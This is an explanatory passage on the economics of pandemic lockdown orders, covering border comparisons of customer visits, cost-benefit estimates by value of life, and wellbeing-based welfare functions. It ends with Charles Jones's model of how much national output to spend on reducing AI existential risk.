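The calculations so far mostly compare a country where people keep apart with one where nobody changes their behaviour. A government deciding whether to issue a lockdown order needs to know what the order itself would change, because frightened people will stay at home without one. The deaths they avoid by doing so, and the sales that restaurants lose, are not effects of the order. A recession, whatever its cause, also changes people's health and incomes, and therefore how much they will pay for safety. Multiplying a number of deaths by a fixed VSL accounts for neither voluntary behaviour nor these effects of a recession.

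### Customer visits on two sides of a border

Most American states issued their orders in the same weeks that people were becoming frightened, so a fall in trade after an order doesn't show that the order caused it. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, dealt with this by comparing businesses in the same commuting zone, or local labour market, under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island were under Illinois's stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa had none. The two economists used location data from about 45 million phones to count visits to 2.25 million shops, restaurants and other businesses from 1 March to 16 May 2020. They then estimated

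ln(visits) = store + zone and week + β × order + θ × local deaths

The store term controls for each business's usual popularity. The zone-and-week term controls for anything that affected a whole commuting zone in a given week, including fear, so β measures only the difference between places with an order and neighbouring places without one.

Without the zone-and-week term or local deaths, β is −0.714, which would mean that orders halved the number of visits. With both included, β is −0.076, a reduction of about 7%. Total visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute 7 percentage points of that fall to the orders. This overstates the orders' effect, because the 7% applies only to the visits that would have remained without an order. By mid-April those were already less than half the normal number, so an order removed only about 3 of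 the 60 points.

Orders reduced visits by an estimated 6.8% in zones bordering a place that never had an order, and by a similar 8.0% in zones where neighbours acted at different times. Lifting an order raised visits by about 5%. Customers also avoided crowds, with visits falling by more than 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses and by about 45% at the quietest fifth. Where orders had large effects, they mostly shifted spending, for instance from restaurants to grocery shops.

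The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research update drivers of economic decline* extended the analysis to two later periods and again found that lockdown orders had a modest effect. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* cites other American research that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed schools and states that had not yet.

The border comparison could still understate the effect of the orders. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may take an order as a sign of how serious the outbreak is. If people in Davenport stayed at home because they had heard about the order in Illinois, the comparison counts their reaction as fear rather than as an effect of the order. The data also leave out factories, offices and the amount spent per visit.

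Other methods attribute more of the economic decline to lockdown orders. Goolsbee and Syverson cite a study that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies but could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied 42 countries and found that whether death rates or the strictness of lockdowns mattered more for GDP growth depended on the statistical method. Stricter measures were also associated with a partial rebound in the next quarter.

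### How a small change in behaviour can save many lives

The share of averted deaths due to orders need not be close to the share of lost trade due to them, because infections multiply and a small change in contact adds up. Orders could therefore have prevented more than a tenth of the deaths that distancing prevented. Suppose that each infected person would otherwise infect exactly one other, and that an order cuts this by 7%. After ten rounds of infection, or about nine weeks at 6.5 days each, the number of new infections per round is down by 52% (0.93¹⁰ = 0.48), and total infections over the period are down by 31%. The real effect would be smaller if people relaxed as deaths fell, and shop visits are only one kind of contact.

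Orders can still be useful when people are already cautious. Syverson told the University of Chicago's business school that people take precautions until the inconvenience equals the reduction in their own risk. They don't fully take into account the risk of infecting others, so there is an economic argument for restricting contact more than people would choose to.

### A baseline with private precautions

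James Broughel and Michael Kotrous, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, tried to count only what the orders added. In the June 2020 draft of *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, their baseline was Imperial's mitigation scenario of isolation, household quarantine and distancing by older people. Imperial had assumed that governments would order the distancing, but Broughel and Kotrous thought older people would do it without an order.

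Greenstone and Nigam had valued this package at $8 trillion as a policy, but in the new calculation it is the baseline without a policy. The first estimate therefore measures the step from no reaction to private caution, and the second measures the step from private caution to legal orders.

Between 1.1 and 1.2 million Americans die in this baseline. Broughel and Kotrous used an Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecast of 116,000 to 174,000 deaths by 4 August with the orders in place. Subtracting these deaths from the baseline gives between 930,000 and 1.1 million deaths averted by the orders.

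They valued each death at $321,000, the average value of what the victims would have produced over the rest of their lives. This figure includes unpaid work such as cooking and childcare, and discounts future years at 5%. They used the economist Anna Scherbina's estimate that suppression costs $5.1 billion a day more than mitigation. They expected the orders to last between 50 and 91 days on average, weighting each state by its GDP.

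| | Lowest net benefit | Highest net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted, at $321,000 each | $299 billion | $353 billion |
| Wages not lost to illness | $57 billion | $314 billion |
| Hospital and intensive care avoided | $65 billion | $251 billion |
| Lasting lung damage avoided | $19 billion | $123 billion |
| Deaths caused or averted by changes in income | −$0.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Total benefits | $440 billion | $1,049 billion |
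| Cost of the orders | $464 billion | $255 billion |
| Net benefit | −$24 billion | $794 billion |

Most of the variation in the estimates comes from illness rather than death. The estimated number of people the orders keep from falling ill ranges from 30 million to 165 million, because in June 2020 nobody knew how many infections there were for each death.

The cost figure is equivalent to 8.7% of GDP for as long as the orders last, which is close to the 7% cut in customer visits that Goolsbee and Syverson found. But many industries don't depend on visits, and the orders sent some customers elsewhere, so the true cost in output may well have been lower.

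### Lives valued by production

The total is much smaller than the Chicago and Wyoming estimates, and it would be easy to credit the more realistic baseline. Most of the difference comes from the price. Valuing the same deaths at the $11.3 million VSL that the two authors adopted in a later version shows the two effects separately:

| Value per death | Baseline with private precautions (0.93–1.1 million averted) | Baseline with no reaction (2.1 million averted) |
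|---|---|---|
| $321,000 | $299–353 billion | $674 billion |
| $11.3 million | $10.5–12.4 trillion | $23.7 trillion |

The benefit falls by about half when the baseline changes and by a factor of 35 when the price changes. The orders in this calculation would easily pass a cost-benefit test at any VSL discussed so far, including the lower values for older people.

Broughel and Kotrous gave several reasons for valuing lives by production rather than by the value of a statistical life (VSL). In their view, economists designed the VSL for small risks to unidentified people, but COVID-19 posed a large risk to an identifiable group. Broughel and Kotrous also wanted to measure what a life is worth to society, which could have invested the money spent on saving it, rather than what one person would pay. A practical advantage of production is that it is in the same units as lost GDP.

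The objection is that production leaves out most of what a person loses by dying. This measure counts a death between ages 25 and 34 as a loss of $1.74 million and a death over 85 as a loss of $138,000, and neither figure reflects whether the person enjoyed being alive. In the version published in 2021, Broughel and Kotrous acknowledged that the approach could in theory count a death as a benefit if the person would have consumed more than they produced. If a retired person would give up half her savings to avoid the virus, that is evidence of the value of her life, but this method ignores it.

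Their warning about mixing measures is harder to dismiss. They calculated that using a VSL would raise the mortality benefits in the published version to between $10.6 trillion and $11.9 trillion, while valuing quality-adjusted life-years at $50,000 each gave $285 billion to $530 billion, close to their own result. But they thought it wrong to subtract a few hundred billion dollars of lost output from the VSL figure and call the rest a net gain. The Wyoming study has the same mismatch between a broad measure of benefits and a narrow measure of costs.

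The published version replaced forecasts with recorded data up to 1 August 2020. Orders had lasted 42 to 65 days, less than the draft assumed, and cost $214 billion to $332 billion. Benefits were $633 billion to $765 billion, so even the lowest net benefit was now positive, at $301 billion.

The main weakness was still the baseline, which assumed that healthy people under 70 would not distance and that no one would wear masks, even though phone data showed that people had changed their movements substantially before the stay-at-home orders. Broughel and Kotrous conceded that if people would have distanced anyway, they had overstated both the benefits and the costs.

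### What a recession does to health and the VSL

When households lose income, they spend less on their own safety and health. Broughel and Kotrous used an estimate that one person dies for every $111 million of lost income. At that rate, the cost of the orders in their draft would lead to between 2,300 and 4,200 deaths. Losing the $65 trillion that Zingales was willing to spend would have killed about 590,000 people, and losing the Wyoming study's $7.2 trillion about 65,000, or 5% of the number that distancing saved in that study. Counting these deaths would not come close to reversing either result.

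*The Intergenerational Welfare Implications of Disease Contagion* (Pretnar, 2020) gives the recession much more weight. In its model, people choose how much to spend on health, and that spending determines their chance of dying at each age. In the pandemic recession, their incomes fall, so they spend less on health. Each dollar they spend also achieves less, because hospitals have put off ordinary care to make room for COVID-19 patients. Life expectancy falls as a result, and so does the VSL.

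Pretnar added up these losses across the population and compared them with the value of the lives lost to the disease. The young lose most from the recession because they live with its effects longest, while the old lose most from the virus. He concluded that policies causing a deep recession were not worthwhile if US deaths in 2020 stayed below 750,000. Such policies could still be justified for a disease like the 1918 influenza, which killed many young adults.

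Recorded deaths in 2020 were about half his threshold, partly because people kept apart, so the low count doesn't show that the orders failed. A test of the orders should compare the deaths they averted with the part of the recession they caused. If Goolsbee and Syverson are right, most of the recession would have happened without the orders.

Pretnar's measure of welfare is also questionable, because the VSL falls when people become poorer and need each dollar more, even if they would enjoy the rest of their lives nearly as much. A fall in the VSL from $10 million to $9 million doesn't mean that everyone has lost a tenth of their life. The evidence on recessions and health is also mixed. Pretnar cites studies in which American infant mortality fell during recessions, and others in which a parent's job loss harmed children's health and schooling.

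Hammitt studied how lost income changes the VSL and found that the answer depends on how long the loss lasts. In his model, a person consumes *c*₁ this year and *c*₂ in each of the *t* years she expects to live after that. With a chance *s* of surviving this year,

VSL = [*u*(*c*₁) + *t* × *u*(*c*₂)] / [*s* × *u*′(*c*₁)]

A brief recession reduces only *c*₁. Each dollar is then worth more to her this year, which raises the denominator, but she still gains nearly as much by surviving. A lasting recession also reduces *c*₂, which lowers the value of all the later years.

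For example, suppose utility is the square root of consumption, which gives the VSL an income elasticity of 1, and *t* is 40. A 10% loss of income for one year reduces a VSL of $10 million to about $9.5 million, and a permanent 10% loss reduces it to $9 million. The gap is smaller with the utility function that Hall and colleagues used. The VSL then falls to about $8.1 million after a one-year loss and $8.0 million after a permanent one, because most of the effect comes from the shortage of money in the first year. Governments can relieve that shortage by borrowing, so the right VSL for judging a policy depends mainly on long-run income.

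### Recorded deaths and output

| Projection or count | US deaths |
|---|---|
| Imperial, nobody reacts | 2.2 million, almost all by August 2020 |
| Imperial, mitigation | 1.1–1.2 million, almost all by August 2020 |
| Forecast of 26 May, with orders | 116,000–174,000 by 4 August 2020 |
| Recorded, people aged 15 and over | 160,802 by 1 August 2020 |
| Recorded, adults | more than 500,000 by 13 February 2021 |
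| Implied by Viscusi's cost of $12.7 trillion | about 1.1 million by the end of 2022 |

Recorded deaths by August 2020 were about a seventh of the number in the mitigation scenario. The orders account for at most part of this difference, which also reflects masks, voluntary distancing by people under 70 and a virus somewhat less deadly than Imperial had assumed. Broughel and Kotrous estimated that 25.8 million adults had caught the virus by then and that 0.6% of them had died.

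Any calculation that stops in August leaves out the deaths in the later rows. After states relaxed their orders, more than 340,000 more people died by mid-February. By the end of 2022, the total had reached the number that Imperial projected for a single wave under mitigation. The orders may therefore have postponed many of the deaths they appeared to avert.

Postponement still had value because doctors learned to treat the disease better and many people were vaccinated before they first caught it. An uncontrolled first wave would not have ended the epidemic, since later variants reinfected people who had recovered. The total for 2022 therefore reflects the effects of distancing and vaccines, and nobody knows what it would have been without them.

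Real GDP fell by 3.5% in 2020 on the first official estimate, or a little under $800 billion, compared with the 6.2% fall in the Goldman Sachs forecast that the Wyoming study used. It then grew by nearly 6% in 2021, which left it about 1.5% below the study's no-virus projection, instead of the 4.5% that the forecast implied. Most of the study's $7.2 trillion cost came from assuming that the gap would never close, so this recovery suggests that the estimate was much too high. However, heavy government borrowing supported the recovery, and future taxpayers will bear some of the cost.

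### Later estimates of what the orders achieved

*Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* summarises three early American studies that compared places before and after their orders. One found that new cases had fallen by 30% one week after counties imposed lockdowns, and another found a 37% fall after 15 days. The third estimated that acting one day earlier would have lowered the national death rate from COVID-19 by 2.4%. In such studies, a change that fear was already causing can look like an effect of the order. Goolsbee and Syverson's border comparison was meant to solve this problem.

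*The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2023 simulation study, varied fear and closures independently. Closing non-essential businesses cut deaths by 35% and raised unemployment by 64% when fear stayed at its estimated level. Greater fear cut deaths by 50% and raised unemployment by 40% when closures were unchanged. In this model, closures therefore raised unemployment more for each death averted than fear did. The percentages depend on how the model represents contact and spending, but the simulation can separate the effects of fear and closures, which are mixed together in most data.

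The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reached a far lower figure by combining estimates from existing studies. In a 2022 working paper, they estimated that the spring 2020 lockdowns in Europe and the United States reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2%, compared with recommendations alone. They revised this to 3.2%, or about 4,000 deaths averted in the United States, in *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023). They excluded studies that forecast deaths with an epidemic model and then attributed the difference between forecast and actual deaths to policy.

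Epidemiologists objected to the meta-analysis's selection of studies and its definition of lockdown. Seth Flaxman, who had used his own model to estimate that interventions averted about three million deaths in 11 European countries, argued that leaving out studies based on disease transmission removed much of the relevant science. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, pointed out that the meta-analysis counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, so by its definition Britain would have been in lockdown continuously for nearly two years.

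Flaxman's model attributed nearly all of the fall in transmission to government measures, so it couldn't show what people would have done without them. But a regression that compares countries' total deaths can easily miss the effect of timing. Governments often acted because deaths were rising, which makes strict policies appear to be associated with bad outcomes, and an order issued after most people are already staying at home will achieve less than one issued before.

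This disagreement greatly affects the cost per life saved. The table divides the $214 billion to $332 billion cost in Broughel and Kotrous's published version by three estimates of the deaths that American orders averted in the first wave. The middle row applies the simulation's 35% to the 160,802 recorded deaths, which gives only a rough estimate for the whole country.

| Source of the estimate | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
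|---|---|---|
| Broughel and Kotrous | 940,000–1.04 million | $0.2–0.4 million |
| Simulation, applied nationally | 87,000 | $2.5–3.8 million |
| Herby, Jonung and Hanke | 4,000 | $54–83 million |

The orders pass a cost-benefit test at almost any price per life in the first row and fail it at any standard VSL in the last. In the middle row they pass at $10 million and at the $4.5 million average from valuing life-years, but not if lives are valued by lost production. The middle row seems the most plausible, since it accounts for fear and is consistent with the calculation for a 7% cut in contact. The last row probably exaggerates the cost, because orders that changed behaviour so little would not have destroyed so much output.

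### Lost schooling and other missing costs

The Cato Institute lists losses that output figures miss, including the last chance to see a dying grandparent, the time single people could have spent finding a partner, and the effects of isolation on mental and physical health. It had no dollar figure for any of these. Broughel and Kotrous also mention a rise in domestic violence and, as an offsetting benefit, a fall in traffic accidents.

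Lost schooling is the largest omitted cost that could plausibly be priced. Every state had closed its schools by 4 April 2020, but Broughel and Kotrous counted only the days of stay-at-home orders and business closures as costs. They acknowledged that even a few months without school could lower children's earnings for life. The Wyoming calculation also left out lost schooling.

The published net benefit of $301 billion to $551 billion would disappear if pupils lost even a small share of their lifetime production. That benefit equals between $6,000 and $11,000 for each of the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools. Broughel and Kotrous put the lifetime production of a child aged 5 to 14 at about $1.17 million, so a loss of between 0.5% and 1% would be enough. If lives were valued at the VSL, the same loss would offset only a small share of the net benefit.

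National tests later showed that the mathematics scores of 13- and 14-year-olds fell by 8 points between 2019 and 2022, the largest drop on record. School closures can't account for all of it, since children also missed school through illness and some parents would have kept them at home. But government decisions probably caused a larger share of the lost schooling than of the lost trade, because families could choose whether to visit an open restaurant but couldn't send their children to a closed school.

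## Replacing willingness to pay with a measure of wellbeing

Social distancing mostly protected older people, while children lost schooling and younger adults lost work. Benefit-cost analysis adds up such gains and losses in dollars, regardless of whom they affect. In June 2020, Matthew Adler, a professor of law and economics at Duke University, argued for adding up wellbeing instead. His paper, *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?*, appeared in *Covid Economics*, a CEPR journal for quick research on the pandemic.

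### How income enters the value of a life

Adler's objection starts from the fact that richer people will pay more for the same cut in risk. In his model, a 40-year-old in the poorest fifth of Americans has a VSL of $3.3 million and one in the richest fifth has a VSL of $37.1 million, about 11 times as much. A year of life at the higher income brings somewhat more wellbeing, but that alone would make the ratio a little under two. The rest of the gap is due to diminishing marginal utility. The richer person has six times the income, so giving up $1,000 lowers her wellbeing by only about a sixth as much.

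Benefit-cost analysis then adds these amounts across people. For a small change,

money value = change in wellbeing ÷ wellbeing from one more dollar

The divisor is smaller for the rich, so their gains and losses count for more. The same change in wellbeing counts six times as much for the richer of the two 40-year-olds. Adler sees no ethical case for such a weight, and he cites surveys about allocating health care that found no public support for favouring the rich.

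US agencies use a single average VSL, which avoids valuing richer people's lives more highly, but the costs of a policy are still measured in unweighted dollars. A loss of $5,000 counts the same for someone living on $20,000 a year as for someone living on $140,000.

### Two social welfare functions

The utilitarian social welfare function, which Hall and colleagues also used, adds up everyone's expected wellbeing. An extra dollar raises this sum more when it goes to a poor person, because it adds more to her wellbeing. But a given gain in wellbeing counts the same whoever receives it.

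A prioritarian social welfare function gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. It first puts each person's wellbeing through a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, and then adds up the results:

utilitarian total = Σ*U*ᵢ

prioritarian total = Σ*g*(*U*ᵢ)

Adler applies *g* to each person's wellbeing over their whole life, as it actually turns out, so someone who dies at 25 counts among the worst off even if she was rich.

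Both rules need a measure of wellbeing. Adler uses the natural logarithm of income divided by $1,000, added up over the years a person lives. He treats $1,000 as a subsistence income, at which another year of life adds no wellbeing.

### An example with two people

Suppose two people of the same age each have 30 years left, this year included, with incomes of $20,000 and $140,000. A policy would cut each person's risk of death this year by 1 in 1,000 and cost each of them $5,000. Adler's measure gives these results:

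| | Poorer person | Richer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL | $1.8 million | $20.8 million | |
| Value of the safety, own VSL | $1,800 | $20,800 | $22,600 |
| Value of the safety, average VSL | $11,300 | $11,300 | $22,600 |
| Cost | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Wellbeing gained from safety | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.238 |
| Wellbeing lost with the income | 0.288 | 0.036 | 0.324 |
| Net change in wellbeing | −0.198 | +0.112 | −0.086 |

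The policy passes a benefit-cost test by more than two to one, and switching to the average VSL doesn't change the total. It fails under the utilitarian rule because the poorer person loses a quarter of her income for safety that she values at $1,800. It fails by a wider margin, at −0.284, under a simple prioritarian rule that counts her gains and losses twice.

The two social welfare functions can also give opposite results. If the policy cost each person $3,000, total wellbeing would rise by 0.054 and the policy would pass under the utilitarian rule. Counting the poorer person's loss twice would make the total −0.019, and the policy would fail.

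### Adler's simulation of 35 groups

Adler tested the methods on a model of the US population with seven ages, from 20 to 80, and five income groups at each age. Without any policy, the risk of death from COVID-19, based on the Imperial projection, rises from 0.024% at age 20 to 7.5% at age 80. The government chooses how much of one year's GDP to give up for social distancing. In the main case, giving up 20% removes half the risk, and giving up 80% removes all of it.

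He also varied how the costs are shared. With proportional costs, everyone loses the same share of income, and with regressive costs, the three poorer groups lose a larger share than the two richer ones. The table gives the best GDP cut under each method. In the optimistic case, giving up 40% of GDP is enough to remove the risk, but in the pessimistic case even giving up 80% removes only half of it.

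| Method | Main case | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average VSL | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Each group's own VSL | 27% | 40% | 7% |
| One average value per life-year | 23% | 40% | 6% |
| Prioritarian, proportional costs | 14% | 23% | 4% |
| Prioritarian, regressive costs | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Utilitarian, proportional costs | 13% | 21% | 4% |
| Utilitarian, regressive costs | 11% | 19% | 4% |

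The results in the first three rows don't depend on who pays. Under the two social welfare functions, dividing the costs more fairly justifies a slightly larger sacrifice, but the choice of method matters much more. The methods differ most in a fourth case, where small cuts in GDP achieve little and most of the protection comes from the last cuts. The recommended sacrifice is then 80% of GDP under the three money-based methods and zero under both social welfare functions.

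The average VSL gives the most extreme answer in the main case because most of the risk falls on older people, whose VSLs in the model are mostly far below the $8.6 million average. The prioritarian rule puts more weight on reducing risks to the young, but distancing reduces their risk much less than older people's. Adler found that these two effects roughly cancel, so the utilitarian and prioritarian answers are close.

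Adler gives two reasons why using each group's own VSL leads to a larger sacrifice than utilitarianism. The VSL approach gives more weight to richer people, who prefer stricter policies, and it treats the last dollar lost as no more painful than the first. He doesn't report how much each contributes, but his inputs are enough for a rough estimate. With proportional costs, a utilitarian rule that, like the VSL approach, left out the growing pain of larger losses would support a cut of about 17%. Of the 14-percentage-point gap between the utilitarian cut (13%) and the VSL cut (27%), about four points come from leaving out that growing pain and ten from weighting people by income.

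Adler did not offer the percentages as advice, and they are not much use as such. His figure of 80% for what it would take to remove the risk came from a draft by Acemoglu and colleagues, whose revised version put it closer to 40%. His model also assumes that people spend all their income in the year they receive it. If they could borrow, the same loss would hurt them less, and they could accept a larger one.

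Social welfare functions also have implications that many people would reject. Within the poorest fifth, Adler's utilitarian rule gives the same cut in risk about nine times as much weight for a 20-year-old as for an 80-year-old, and his prioritarian rule gives it 32 times as much. The American public rejected a 37% discount for older people in 2003. The utilitarian rule also still favours the rich, though it gives the richest 40-year-olds only about twice as much weight as the poorest. Adler made the prioritarian weight strong enough to mostly cancel this preference, so the formula includes a judgement about fairness.

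### Suppression, control and uncontrolled spread

Adler also worked with a group of economists and philosophers that included Hammitt. *Assessing the Wellbeing Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Three Policy Types* (Adler, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) compares one long lockdown that nearly eliminates the virus (suppression) with repeated short lockdowns whenever deaths pass a threshold (control). They varied the starting date between weeks 10 and 23 of the epidemic. The first wave is almost over by week 23, so starting then is close to uncontrolled spread.

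Their simulation first shows how much the best policy depends on the price of a life-year. With a VSL of 150 times GDP per person, early suppression is best. If each life-year is valued at three times GDP per person, suppression still beats control, but letting the virus spread first is also acceptable. If each is valued at GDP per person, the best choice is to start either policy very late, which means accepting most of the deaths.

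They then used a social welfare function in which a gain for someone half as well off counts four times as much. If the costs are regressive, the best time to start control is very late. If richer people pay a larger share of their income, early suppression is better than late suppression, and very late is no longer the best time to start control. Concern for the worse off can therefore support either more or less distancing. According to *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom, 2021), which one it supports depends on whether the disease or the cost of controlling it falls harder on the poor.

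A later model by the same group, with Rémi Turquier, produced less divided results. *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic* (Adler, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) simulated lockdowns that start and stop according to how full intensive care units are, with people also cutting their own contacts when infections rise. The strictest policy ranked best, and the ranking hardly changed whether someone half as well off was given four times the weight or about 1,000 times. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis with the VSL produced a similar ranking.

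The method changes the answer much more in Adler's first paper because the two models treat costs differently. In the first, more safety always means less income, so every policy involves a tradeoff between the old and the young. In the second, a very strict lockdown nearly ends the epidemic and lets the economy restart sooner. Moving from a lenient policy to a moderate one hurts younger and poorer groups, but moving from a moderate policy to a strict one benefits every group on average, so it doesn't matter how much weight each person gets.

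That result depends on lockdowns that cut contacts by as much as 90%. Goolsbee and Syverson found that American orders reduced customer visits by only about 7%, so few US states could have counted on achieving that result. The model also assumes that the government knows how the virus will behave and that the pandemic fades after two years. As the 2020 brief warned, suppression could take more than four months of lockdown, and a government that gave up halfway would have incurred most of the cost and only postponed the infections.

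### People's own choices and unpaid compensation

Defenders of the VSL argue that it respects people's own choices. On this view, if a poor person would rather keep $5,000 than remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, making her buy the safety leaves her worse off by her own judgment. The Cato Institute's *Balancing Tradeoffs between Liberties and Lives* calls cost-benefit analysis a rational framework for pandemic decisions, with a value per life based on what workers will give up for safety.

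This is a good argument for using each person's own VSL, but it counts against the single average that agencies use. Adler gives the example of a million 40-year-olds in the poorest fifth who could each avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, at a total cost of $50 million. At the average VSL, avoiding that risk is worth $86 million, so the policy passes a cost-benefit test, even though the group would pay only $33 million for it.

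The choices may also reflect people's circumstances more than their values. In the 2020 recession, many essential workers had to accept more dangerous jobs for little or no extra pay. The LPE Project's *The Value of a Statistical Life* argues that the weaker workers' bargaining position is, the less they will appear to value their lives. A social welfare function partly addresses this problem because it doesn't treat a low willingness to pay as a sign that someone has little to lose.

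The other defence is that taxes and transfers can deal with distribution. In this view, which the legal scholar Louis Kaplow has developed most fully, the government should choose the policy with the largest total net benefit and then use the tax system to share the gains so that nobody ends up worse off.

In the two-person example, this works if the transfer happens. Suppose the richer person pays the poorer one $4,000, so the richer bears $9,000 of the cost and the poorer $1,000. Compared with having no policy, the richer person gains 0.082 and the poorer gains 0.039, so the policy passes the utilitarian and prioritarian tests as well as the benefit-cost test. Without the transfer, the poorer person loses 0.198, even though the richer person could have compensated her.

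Adler makes the same point in general terms. If the government does pay compensation, the policy and the compensation together pass any test that counts making everyone better off as an improvement, so the VSL isn't needed. If it doesn't, some people are worse off, and the defence doesn't justify ignoring them.

For large policies, full compensation may not be possible. Under all three money-based methods in Adler's simulation, every cut in GDP from 1% to 80% ranks above doing nothing. But once the cut reaches 37%, the people who gain could not fully compensate those who lose, even if they gave up everything the policy was worth to them. At 80%, the optimal cut under the average VSL, only six of the 35 groups gain. For those who want to keep benefit-cost analysis, Adler suggested in The Regulatory Review that analysts should at least calculate what each person would actually pay.

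The 27% cut passes the compensation test, but everyone aged 40 or under loses and everyone aged 60 or over gains. Sharing the gains would require large taxes on older people and large payments to younger people, which Adler thought unlikely. Unemployment benefits moved some of the cost away from people who lost their jobs in 2020. But the US government also sent relief payments to retired people and borrowed much of the money, so younger taxpayers will be repaying it for longer than the people whom distancing protected most.

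## Charles Jones's use of the pandemic to price AI risk

People who want governments to spend more on AI safety sometimes apply the pandemic formula to human extinction. Suppose a programme would lower the chance that AI kills every American by one in a million. Among 330 million people that averts 330 expected deaths, and at a VSL of $10 million it is worth

330,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $10 million = $3.3 billion

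Two of the objections to the pandemic estimates hardly apply here. Extinction would kill people of every age, so the average victim would lose about 40 years of life rather than 14. The sum is also only $10 per American, which is too little to change how much anyone values money. But the multiplication doesn't show what it would cost to lower the risk by one in a million, or how anyone could tell that a programme had done so.

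In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who wrote the 2020 consumption study with Hall and Klenow, asks what share of national output should go to lowering that risk. The details below come from the March 2025 working paper, which later became a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book.

### From 4% of output to $100,000 per person

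Jones starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so he suggests that a comparable investment could be worthwhile. Scaled proportionally, giving up 4% of output for a 0.3% risk would imply giving up about 13% for a 1% risk, but Jones doesn't take the comparison that far. He writes that it has many limitations and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. He uses the pandemic mainly as a reason to apply the same method to AI risk.

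At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones reasons that if the danger falls sometime in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over that period, investing about 5% of GDP a year.

The $100,000 figure assumes a constant price per unit of risk, although Jones's full model includes diminishing marginal utility. Jones values a life at $10 million, or roughly 180 times average annual consumption of about $56,000. By the linear formula from the 2020 study, avoiding a 1% risk is then worth 180% of one year's consumption, which nobody could pay in a year. With γ = 2, the correction for large risks reduces this to 64% (1.8/2.8) if people pay it all in one year. If they spread it over 20 years, as Jones has in mind, they would pay about 8.3% of consumption annually, compared with 9% without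 the correction.

### The model

A representative person has an income *y* and spends *x* of it on safety for a period of *T* years. At the end of the period there is a single chance δ(*x*) that AI kills everyone, which is smaller the more people have spent. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

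where β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar given up costs as much wellbeing today as it adds through a better chance of survival. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three things:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *L*

Here *s* is the share of income spent, the elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and *L* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Using values he considers low, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of output.

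To go further he needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk, and he uses

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α controls how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate.

In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. This would reduce the risk to 0.75%, the figure in Jones's August 2025 slides. The period is ten years, after which a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value of her life to $7.5 million. After discounting at 1% a year, that is about 120 years of consumption.

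The value of life in this list is based on decades of wage studies, but nobody has measured how extinction risk responds to spending. Jones therefore chose round numbers for the two effectiveness inputs and varied them.

### Baseline, variations and simulations

At the baseline the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

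| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
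| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds one future population the size of today's, with each life valued at twice that of a 40-year-old. The other rows include only people alive today. When spending is more effective, the best share to spend can be lower (12.5% against 15.8%) because less spending is needed.

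Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the fraction that a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from five to 20 years.

| | Main simulation | Some concern for future generations | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
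| Runs in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it returns. In Jones's approximation this happens when

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

*W* is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of consumption. At the baseline, *W* is 0.6 and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worthwhile. Spending would not be worthwhile if the money were a fifth as effective, if only a tenth of the risk were removable, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

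### Ten years of cost counted as one

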